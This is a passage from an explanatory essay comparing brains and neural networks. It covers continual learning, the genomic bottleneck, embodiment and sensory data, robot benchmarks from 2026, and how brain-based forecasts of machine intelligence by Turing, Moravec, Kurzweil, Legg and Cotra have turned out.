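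A unit with two weights can show how learning a new output undoes an old one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set both weights to 1, so it outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. We then train it to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second weight has no effect on this output, so training changes only the first, which rises to 3. The unit now outputs 4 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both outputs right, and training finds them if we keep mixing in the old example.

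This remedy is called replay, and the brain seems to use something similar. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus learns new events quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older knowledge. Replay is harder for someone adapting a published language model, because the developer may not have released the original training data.

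To choose its next token, a language model uses a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that when a model is trained on new text, forgetting is concentrated in the lists for tokens that the text rarely uses. A one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven test settings where training was stable, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Combining this change with replay removed 80% in a test with Korean text. Repairing the lists after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to act during training.

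Other work tests whether a model can learn a series of lessons. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that wrote twenty facts, one after another, into the weights of Qwen3 models. The models were better at using a fact in unfamiliar questions when they were trained on varied examples of it than when the same examples were repeated. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that updates a model during use, based on the results of its actions, and rehearses earlier experience to limit forgetting. These are useful steps, but a new employee may learn twenty facts in a morning and build on them for years.

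The main alternative leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model more text as input. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that stores new information in an external network of linked facts, which rules out catastrophic forgetting because the model never changes. Contexts have also become much longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a model that can take in a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears that many words in around three weeks.

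A long context or a good set of notes works well for anything that someone can write down, but it is a weaker substitute for practice. A person who has read every manual on negotiation still improves by negotiating, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words. A model can learn a little of this kind of skill from examples in its context, but it has to reread them each time, and the effect ends when they are removed.

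Fixed weights are also partly a commercial choice. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is "loss of certification", not computing time. Test results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one particular set of weights, so they may no longer hold if the weights change. Employers accept a similar risk when they hire people, whose habits change after the job interview. Companies may accept it with AI too if continual learning becomes valuable enough.

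Sutskever thinks it will. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being is not a general intelligence in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagined releasing a system like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. By late 2026 researchers had methods that reduced forgetting and systems that remembered what users told them, but none of the studies above shows a model learning a profession over months of work.

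### What the genome can specify

A newborn's brain differs from a network with random weights because evolution has already shaped it. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to evolution rather than to clever learning during their lives. Spiders hunt soon after birth, and related species of mice dig burrows of different shapes even if they grow up in a laboratory and have never seen a burrow.

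Yet the human genome is far too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. To name one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is some 600,000 times too few to list every connection in the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take around 58,000 bits, far fewer than the 200 million in its genome.

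Zador concluded that the human genome can specify only rules for wiring a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. He called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it helps, because a short set of rules has no room for the details of one environment and has to capture what is useful in many. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one, compressing those weights by several orders of magnitude. The larger network could then perform close to its fully trained level before training on any data itself, and on harder problems it also adapted better to new tasks.

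People have used the genome's size to argue both for and against the idea that babies inherit much of their brains' structure. Its size rules out only an exact list of the connections in a brain like ours. A rule as short as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can specify billions of synapses, so a small genome can still give a baby an excellent start. A network with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up over 1,000 times as much storage as the genome. Engineers could therefore easily store whatever information babies inherit, but nobody knows how hard it would be to find.

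### Whether pretraining is evolution or childhood

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If it corresponds to a person's childhood, networks learn many thousands of times less efficiently than people. If it instead corresponds to evolution, which shaped the brain before the person began to learn, the fair comparison is between a person learning something new and a pretrained model doing the same.

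Zador favoured an analogy closer to evolution, writing that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name as "supervised learning". Pretraining resembles evolution in that it begins with random weights and produces general abilities that later learning can use. But in pretraining a network also learns facts that no genome contains, such as the capital of Peru, and it stores what it learns directly in its weights, whereas evolution has to fit everything into the limited capacity of the genome.

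Patel put both comparisons to Sutskever, who said that pretraining is meant to fill both roles but has no real human equivalent. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply and would not make some of the mistakes that AI makes.

Sutskever also claimed, more broadly, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. He also described models that introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when told about the second.

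Inheritance could explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, since their ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever doubted that it explains how people learn mathematics and programming, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He inferred that people may have "better machine learning, period".

This is a good argument against an inherited talent for programming, but it does not rule out inheritance in general. Evolution could have produced the better learning method, and people may do mathematics with circuits that evolved to process space and quantity. He also offered no measurement. The stories about students and bugs fit his claim, but they are based on the models of 2025, and a model can improve at fixing bugs without becoming a more efficient learner. A direct test would take a skill absent from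 the training data and count how many examples people and models each need to learn it.

Sutskever said that people are proof that such learning is possible, and he did not present the difference as a permanent limit. His point applies the existence-proof argument to learning instead of to intelligence as a whole. He did mention that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which could be an obstacle.

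### Learning through many copies

Even if one copy of a network learns slowly, a developer can run thousands of copies. This is one of Hinton's main reasons for expecting digital intelligence to overtake people. In a talk in Toronto in October 2023, he stressed the advantages that digital systems gain from what Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*, calls "their ability to be copied and share information".

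Copies of a network can share what they learn because they have identical weights. Suppose one weight is 0.5 in two copies that work on different data. Training on the first copy's data would raise the weight by 0.10, and training on the second's would lower it by 0.04. The average is an increase of 0.03, so both copies set the weight to 0.53. In ordinary training, a single network that processed both sets of data would make the same correction, because the slope of an average error is the average of the slopes. Developers already train large models across thousands of chips this way. If copies learn separately for a long time before they combine, their weights diverge and averaging works less well.

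People cannot share what they learn by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains have matching synapses. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it from them. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, while two copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion numbers at each training step.

Hinton's point is compatible with Sutskever's. Together, a thousand copies of a network gain almost three years of experience in a day. If the network needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, the copies learn it about as fast as one person does. Every copy then has the skill, while the next person has to learn it from the beginning.

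Pooling therefore makes up for poor sample efficiency only where there is a lot of experience to pool. A thousand copies of a model can practise on a thousand different programs, but if a disease has broken out only once, they all have the same outbreak to learn from. To learn from their work, the copies also need permission to use their customers' data and weights that change after release.

### How a difference can stop mattering

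A real difference between brains and networks may not limit what networks can do, for any of three reasons. Earlier predictions that networks would never learn some ability often overlooked at least one of these reasons.

Networks can make up for this difference with more data or practice. Those that cannot form English questions after training on 100 million words can do so after training on trillions, at a price developers have been willing to pay. This works only as long as enough data or practice is available.

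A difference between how brains and networks learn can be irrelevant to how well a network performs a task. For example, backpropagation uses the same connection strengths in both the forward and backward directions. A computer can read the same stored number twice, but a brain has no obvious way to keep its backward connections equal to its forward ones. Solving this problem would tell us about brains, but it would not make a network better at translation.

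Later designs can also remove a difference between brains and networks. In 2020, GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it lost the start of a long conversation, which a person would have remembered. Longer contexts and external memory have largely fixed this without changing how the network learns its weights.

It remains unresolved whether networks can learn a new skill from little experience and keep it. Scale helps least with this problem because, by definition, there is little experience to learn from. The difference is relevant to much skilled work, and researchers have so far tested the designs that might remove it only on small networks or short lists of facts. People can learn this way with a genome of 750 megabytes and a few hours of practice, so it is possible, but their example doesn't show whether a modest change to today's networks would be enough.

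## Bodies, senses and the physical world

A child learns while crawling, grasping and looking around, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. Sceptics base three separate claims on this contrast: that thought needs a body, that it needs sensory experience, and that physical skill is hard for machines. If either of the first two is true, a program that has only read text can never reason as well as a person. If only the third is true, such a program might reason well but still be unable to load a dishwasher.

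### Whether thought needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time stored their knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write down everything people know, because much of it is know-how that comes from living in a body. In a later edition he used chairs as an example. No list of shapes covers kitchen chairs, deck chairs and dentists' chairs. They are all chairs because people sit in them, and to understand sitting you need to know that knees bend and legs get tired. People know this from having sat down. A program would need it written down, along with further facts to explain those facts, and Dreyfus saw no end to the list.

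Decades of trouble with hand-written rules largely supported Dreyfus's view. But neural networks learn patterns from examples instead of relying on such rules, which is closer to how he thought people acquire skills. His argument applies to them only if we also assume that a system needs a body to acquire these skills from examples.

Research on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, offers some support for that premise. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. When the researchers later lowered them towards a table, the kittens that had walked put out their paws and the ones that had ridden did not. The riders caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. Animals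 apparently need to move in order to learn to guide their movements by sight, but the experiment did not test anything like reasoning.

Olaf Hauk and colleagues (2004) found that reading the word "kick" activates brain areas involved in moving the foot, and reading "pick" activates areas involved in moving the fingers. This could mean that people understand such words by rehearsing the actions. If so, people who have never had hands should struggle to understand what hands do. But Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people born with very short arms or none recognised and predicted other people's hand movements about as well as anyone else.

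Language models are a more direct test of whether a thinking machine needs a body, because they have never had one. They can explain why a dentist's chair is a chair, and they now prove theorems and write software. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that this understanding comes from the people who wrote the training text, all of whom had bodies. That is probably true, but it means a machine can get the benefit of a body without having one. Bodies also let people learn about causes by changing something and seeing what happens. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message does the same thing with files. If we judge thinking by what a system can do, a thinking machine does not seem to need its own body.

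### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's argument is about data. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he allows roughly one byte per second for each. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At four bytes per token, Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens of training text come to about 5 × 10¹³ bytes, less than half of what a four-year-old has seen. LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In an earlier version of the comparison, recorded in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), LeCun allowed ten bytes per fibre and concluded that text is too scarce and carries too little information to teach a machine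 how the world works.

One byte per fibre is a realistic rate. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about ten million bits per second, or 2.5 million bytes per second for two eyes. However, much of this data is redundant, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. The table shows how much the child's total depends on what we count.

| What we count | Bytes per second | Total by age four |
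|---|---|---|
| Vision, LeCun's earlier rate | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Vision, LeCun's later rate | 2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision, compressed like watchable online video | 125,000 | 7 × 10¹² |
| Information that guides behaviour | 1.25 | 7 × 10⁷ |

The last row uses an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) that human thought and action proceed at about ten bits per second. Text can also be compressed. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla shrank a sample of Wikipedia to about a twelfth of its size, and at that ratio Motif 3's text comes to 4 × 10¹² bytes. With both streams compressed, the child is still ahead, but by less than a factor of two, which is well within the uncertainty of these figures.

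LeCun replies, as Le records, that a network needs redundancy when it learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. If no part of a video gave any clue to another, the network could not predict one part from the rest. He is right, but redundancy also makes bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn. For example, the sentence "glass breaks when you drop it" can teach as much as dozens of accidents, while a whole book may not teach anyone how tightly to hold a wet glass.

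People who are blind from birth are a better test of whether a mind needs all this visual data. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke described a blind girl of two and a half who learned the routes from one object in a room to several others. She could then go directly between those other objects, along paths she had never taken. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults what animals look like. The two groups largely agreed about size and shape and differed most about colour, although people often mention colour in conversation. This suggests that blind people work out much about an animal's appearance from other things they know, rather than memorising descriptions.

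We can apply LeCun's rule to a blind child. The skin has roughly 230,000 nerve fibres for touch, and the two ears have about 60,000 for hearing. At one byte per second each, these fibres deliver 1.7 × 10¹³ bytes in four years, a third of what Motif 3 was trained on. Blind children still learn to talk, reason and find their way around, so a mind does not need 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. But these children can touch, hear and move, so their development cannot show that text alone would be enough.

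### What text and video teach about objects

Networks learn more about space from text than LeCun's argument would suggest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models, which learn only from text, the names of thousands of places. Using a weighted sum of the network's activity, as in the brain studies, they could estimate the latitude and longitude even of places they had held back for testing. LeCun predicted in 2022 that a model would never learn from text what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, but later models answered such questions easily. Still, knowing such facts is much less than knowing whether a particular sofa will fit round a particular corner.

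Video contains more of this detail. LeCun thinks models cannot learn from it by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, because too much of a scene is unpredictable. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1). The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and a whole frame of such guesses is a blur. The Next Web explains that his alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a scene, so it can ignore details that nobody could guess. Modern video generators instead avoid the blur by producing one possible future rather than the average of all of them.

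Researchers test what such networks have learned about objects with a method from infant research, which relies on the fact that infants look longer at events that seem impossible. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes the version for machines, IntPhys, which pairs a possible video with an impossible one and checks whether the model's prediction error is higher for the impossible one. In some impossible videos, an object disappears while behind a screen. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) reported that V-JEPA, a network built on LeCun's idea, got 98% of these pairs right, while a network that predicted pixels stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. On IntPhys 2, a harder 2025 version with more complex scenes, most models scored near 50% and people were almost perfect.

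A high score may not mean that a network understands objects. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many such tests from superficial cues in appearance or motion. One remedy is to use pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers and give credit only if the model gets both right. A low score can also mislead, because a network may understand solid objects but forget what went behind a screen. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) therefore introduces a test with only two frames. One question in it is whether a supported object falls when its support is removed.

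Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws or remember examples. They trained the networks on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple physics. The networks predicted motion accurately for speeds within the range in their training data. Outside that range, they tended to imitate the closest training example, so they might show a fast ball moving at the speed of a slower one. Language models that also accept images have similar gaps. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which these models failed to reason about physical changes and lacked some of the basic knowledge about objects that psychologists find in infants.

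A simulated robot experiment shows how this gap affects behaviour. 新智元's Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a leading model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. It could carry out the right action but had not worked out which one the pot required. The evidence from text, video and robots suggests that a machine can reason well with little or no sensory experience, but that text is a less reliable source for learning how things behave when someone handles them.

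### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so animals do both extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people find it tiring because they are still bad at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

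The paradox does not fit every case. Recognising objects is also an ancient skill, yet networks became good at it in 2012, long before they were good at mathematics. Developers had over a million labelled photographs to train them on. They have had nothing comparable for movement, because people post words and pictures online but do not record the forces their fingers apply. A shortage of data would explain why robots lag behind chatbots without the need to invoke evolution. It would also mean that robots could improve quickly once developers find a substitute.

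### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

The program that turns a robot's camera images and other sensor readings into movements is called a policy. In 2023, Google researchers made one by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Many developers have since used the same method.

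The resulting policies are still unreliable. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots, such as hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. The best policy, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its trials. Experts who operated the same kinds of arm by remote control completed all of theirs, so the problem was the policies' control of the arms. In a set of 42 simulated tasks, the experts succeeded 76% of the time and the best policy 8.8%. When the researchers varied the lighting, background and clutter, that policy's score on one group of tasks fell from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2. In its paper *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence had already called coping with such changes the field's biggest challenge, since homes and their contents differ.

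A general-purpose language model then overtook the specialised policies. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control the simulated RoboDojo arms without any training for the benchmark. At each turn the model received three camera images and the arms' positions, then chose where the grippers should go next, and ordinary software calculated how to bend the joints. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 robot policies, although it also received a written description of each task, which the policies did not. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up.

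GPT-6 Astra's successes and failures fit Moravec's observation. It arranged digits to make the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no robot policy reached 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best robot policy. In one failure, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It also had trouble with moving objects and with tasks that require coordinating two hands.

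A model that writes its own control programs seems to handle new tasks better than a policy that has learned particular movements. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports that four learned policies completed between 0.7% and 4.4% of simulated multi-step household tasks absent from their training data. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a language-model system with no learned policy that completed 28.1% of unseen tasks in that benchmark, about the same as its 26.3% on tasks the policies had practised. A rival system that combined a language model with a learned policy completed 47.5% of the practised tasks and 15% of the unseen ones.

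Models have quickly become better at controlling robots since September 2026. The company XDOF tests them on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

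In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the same model controlled a simulated humanoid robot and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts after five practice rounds per task. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But all the models tested got a total of only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

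Speed and cost are further obstacles. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finishes about 10%, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the model would finish 90% within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about 25% at the average pace of the past two years. Three months of data are not enough to tell which projection is better.

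Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding and general test scores predict, and suggests that developers have been training their models specifically for robots. These gains are therefore not good evidence that training on text teaches a model to control a robot.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the company Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes near San Francisco that they had never entered. The robots used a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left out a single toy, for instance, or if a person intervened even once for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Figure ran the test itself and had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere,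 so only the homes and objects were new.

Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a large collection of recorded human behaviour, and then on the chores. A second model with the same design and chore data, but no training on Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. This comparison is more informative than Helix 2.5's success rate, and it is good evidence that missing data explains much of Moravec's paradox. Figure says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it gains 16,000 hours, LeCun's estimate of a four-year-old's waking life, in less than eight hours.

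A success rate of 56% is still far too low for a household robot. If each chore succeeds or fails independently, a robot will complete all three in a home only about 18% of the time. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) notes that buyers of a rival robot, 1X's NEO, can book a remote human expert to supervise difficult tasks.

Robots do much better where people arrange the surroundings for them. In a ten-month trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW put extra barriers around the work, and the parts and their destination stayed the same. Of the three claims, the one about physical skill has by far the best support as a description of what machines can do in late 2026. Given the recent gains, it is a weak basis for predicting that their abilities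 will stay the same.

### Physical work and "all of them"

Sutskever told the Toronto graduates that AI will do "all" the things people can do. Those include nursing, plumbing, cooking and looking after toddlers, so a model that could do every job done on a screen would still fall well short of his prediction. A model's ability to prove theorems and write software is good evidence about its reasoning, but it is very little evidence about whether a machine can do physical work such as turning a patient over in bed.

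Some work with robots is done on a screen. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed a set of tasks with a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team had the year before. An earlier Claude model had failed even to connect to the robot. AI that can write control software and build simulations this quickly will probably speed up robotics, though the report says language models are far from having solved it.

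AI also needs machines to do physical work. A company can copy a program onto thousands of chips in an afternoon, but it has to manufacture each robot. Salvador reports that about five million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, and that factories were installing a little over 600,000 a year. Most of these are fixed arms or similar equipment that could not make a bed whatever software they ran. Even if a model learned every manual trade tomorrow, it would take years to build enough robots to do much of the world's physical work.

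## How dated forecasts based on the brain turned out

Several people have used the brain to predict when machines will match human abilities, and some of their predictions can now be checked. The best-known forecasts came from Alan Turing in 1950, Hans Moravec in 1988 and 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005, the AI researcher Shane Legg in the years after 2000, and Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Most of these forecasts cover how fast or large computers will become, what machines will then be able to do, and when. Each part needs a separate score because a forecaster can be right about hardware and wrong about what it makes possible.

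### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would identify them correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

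Turing based the storage figure partly on the brain. He cited estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits for its capacity, favoured the lower ones, and guessed that most of it held visual memories that the game would not require. He also calculated that 60 people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could produce 10⁹ digits in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

A capacity of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, about as much working memory as a good home computer had in 2000. But no program of the time could play the imitation game nearly as well as Turing had predicted. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. This nominally met Turing's figure, but the pose gave judges a reason to excuse the chatbot's poor English and ignorance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a much better test, using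 five-minute games like Turing's. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. On that evidence, computers did gain the ability Turing predicted, but about 25 years later than he expected.

Turing's storage figure looks far too low. Interrogators in the same study took Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, for the human 56% of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might also fool interrogators, but nobody has shown that a program can do so in the 125 megabytes Turing predicted.

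### What Moravec predicted

People disagree about what Moravec forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts", and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the same date. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano objected that this misreads the book.

The text of Moravec's book supports Shulman and Christiano. Moravec thought a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. Those dates are for hardware. For ability, the book contains the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and a description of the book on a Social Science Research Council website also mentions a "forty-year timetable".

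Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec explained why he did not expect the first sufficiently fast supercomputer to produce human-level AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

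Moravec had been bolder in the 1970s. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that the computers of the time were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and suggested that engineers could close the gap in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his early dates had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody made that effort, so the forecast was never properly tested, though its assumption about what governments would fund was wrong.

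Moravec's 1988 hardware forecasts came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and exceeded 10 trillion operations per second. A $699 graphics card passed the same speed in 2017, 13 years before Moravec expected personal computers to reach it.

By 1998 Hans Moravec had raised his estimate of the speed needed to match the brain to 100 trillion instructions per second, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a home graphics card, reached it in January 2025, though it cost $1,999. But the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes he allowed for the brain.

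The predicted abilities have lagged behind the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He estimated that this would take 5,000 million instructions per second. Desktop computers passed that speed well before 2010, but nobody had built the robots by then. The Figure robots that tidied strangers' living rooms in September 2026 are roughly what he described, 16 years late and still unreliable. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec also moved his date for a freely moving machine with human intellect to 2040.

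Moravec argued that greater computing power eventually leads to human abilities. He also said it would count against this claim if robots still lacked some skills after they had enough power to match a whole brain. By his own estimate, a home graphics card now has that power, and robots still struggle to load a dishwasher. So that much computing power does not produce the skills by itself, though better software could still turn out to produce them on the same hardware.

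### Why hardware mattered, and who paid for it

Moravec's dates relied on the claim that faster computers make AI improve. His summary of a book chapter, *Power and Presence* (1998), gives the history behind this claim. Between the 1960s and the late 1980s, the price of the machines that AI researchers used fell from about $10 million to $10,000. Computing became cheaper just as quickly, so their machines stayed at about a million instructions per second for three decades. Once their computers became faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. AlexNet and its successors later fitted the same pattern.

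Chess had been an exception, because companies lent their best machines for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec took this as support for his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec chose that fraction after the match, so the match did not test his estimate.

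Moravec was wrong about who would pay for large computers. His economic argument compared the cost of one machine with that of one worker. But a trained network can serve millions of customers, which is why companies have spent billions of dollars on the supercomputers he expected to be reserved for physics. He came close to seeing this in the 1998 article, where he imagined large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would learn from training data and copy the results into many robots. This is broadly how developers now make AI, but with much more computing power. A thousand of his robot brains would perform 10¹⁷ instructions per second, while 100,000 H100 chips, the number in a cluster xAI built in 2024, can perform about 10²⁰ operations per second.

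### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used Moravec's retina calculation and other estimates to arrive at a cautious figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for matching the brain's functions. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Japan's K computer reached it in 2011. Personal computers fell short. A $699 graphics card from 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, less than a 300th of Kurzweil's figure.

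Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If a five-minute test counts, GPT-4.5 passed four years early. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029, uses a much harder version in which judges interview each contestant for two hours.

Even if he wins, he was wrong about the method. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and working out how each region functions. Researchers still cannot reproduce everything a worm's 302 neurons do, and the programs that pass for human were trained on text.

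Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, based his date mostly on growth trends and relied on the brain less than people often suppose. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists him with Moravec and Kurzweil as someone who based a date on the brain's operations per second. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, however, Legg said he had formed his view around 2001, after an earlier book by Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He compared the growth in data with human experience, reasoning that by the 2020s developers could train systems on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

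At the end of 2011, Legg gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that had learned nearly all of these abilities. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in May 2022, more than two years after that deadline. It captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg's forecast for human-level AI remains open.

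### Cotra's growth rates

According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Events in 2026 cannot refute that forecast, but they can test the growth rates behind it. Scott Alexander tested them in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model builds on Cotra's and shares many of its assumptions.

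The comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the two multiply. If a new method reaches a given ability with a third of the compute, a developer who uses it with the old amount of compute reaches an ability that would previously have taken three times as much.

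| Growth per year | Expected | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Over six years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, and growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by 1.5 million. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the difference in orders of magnitude.

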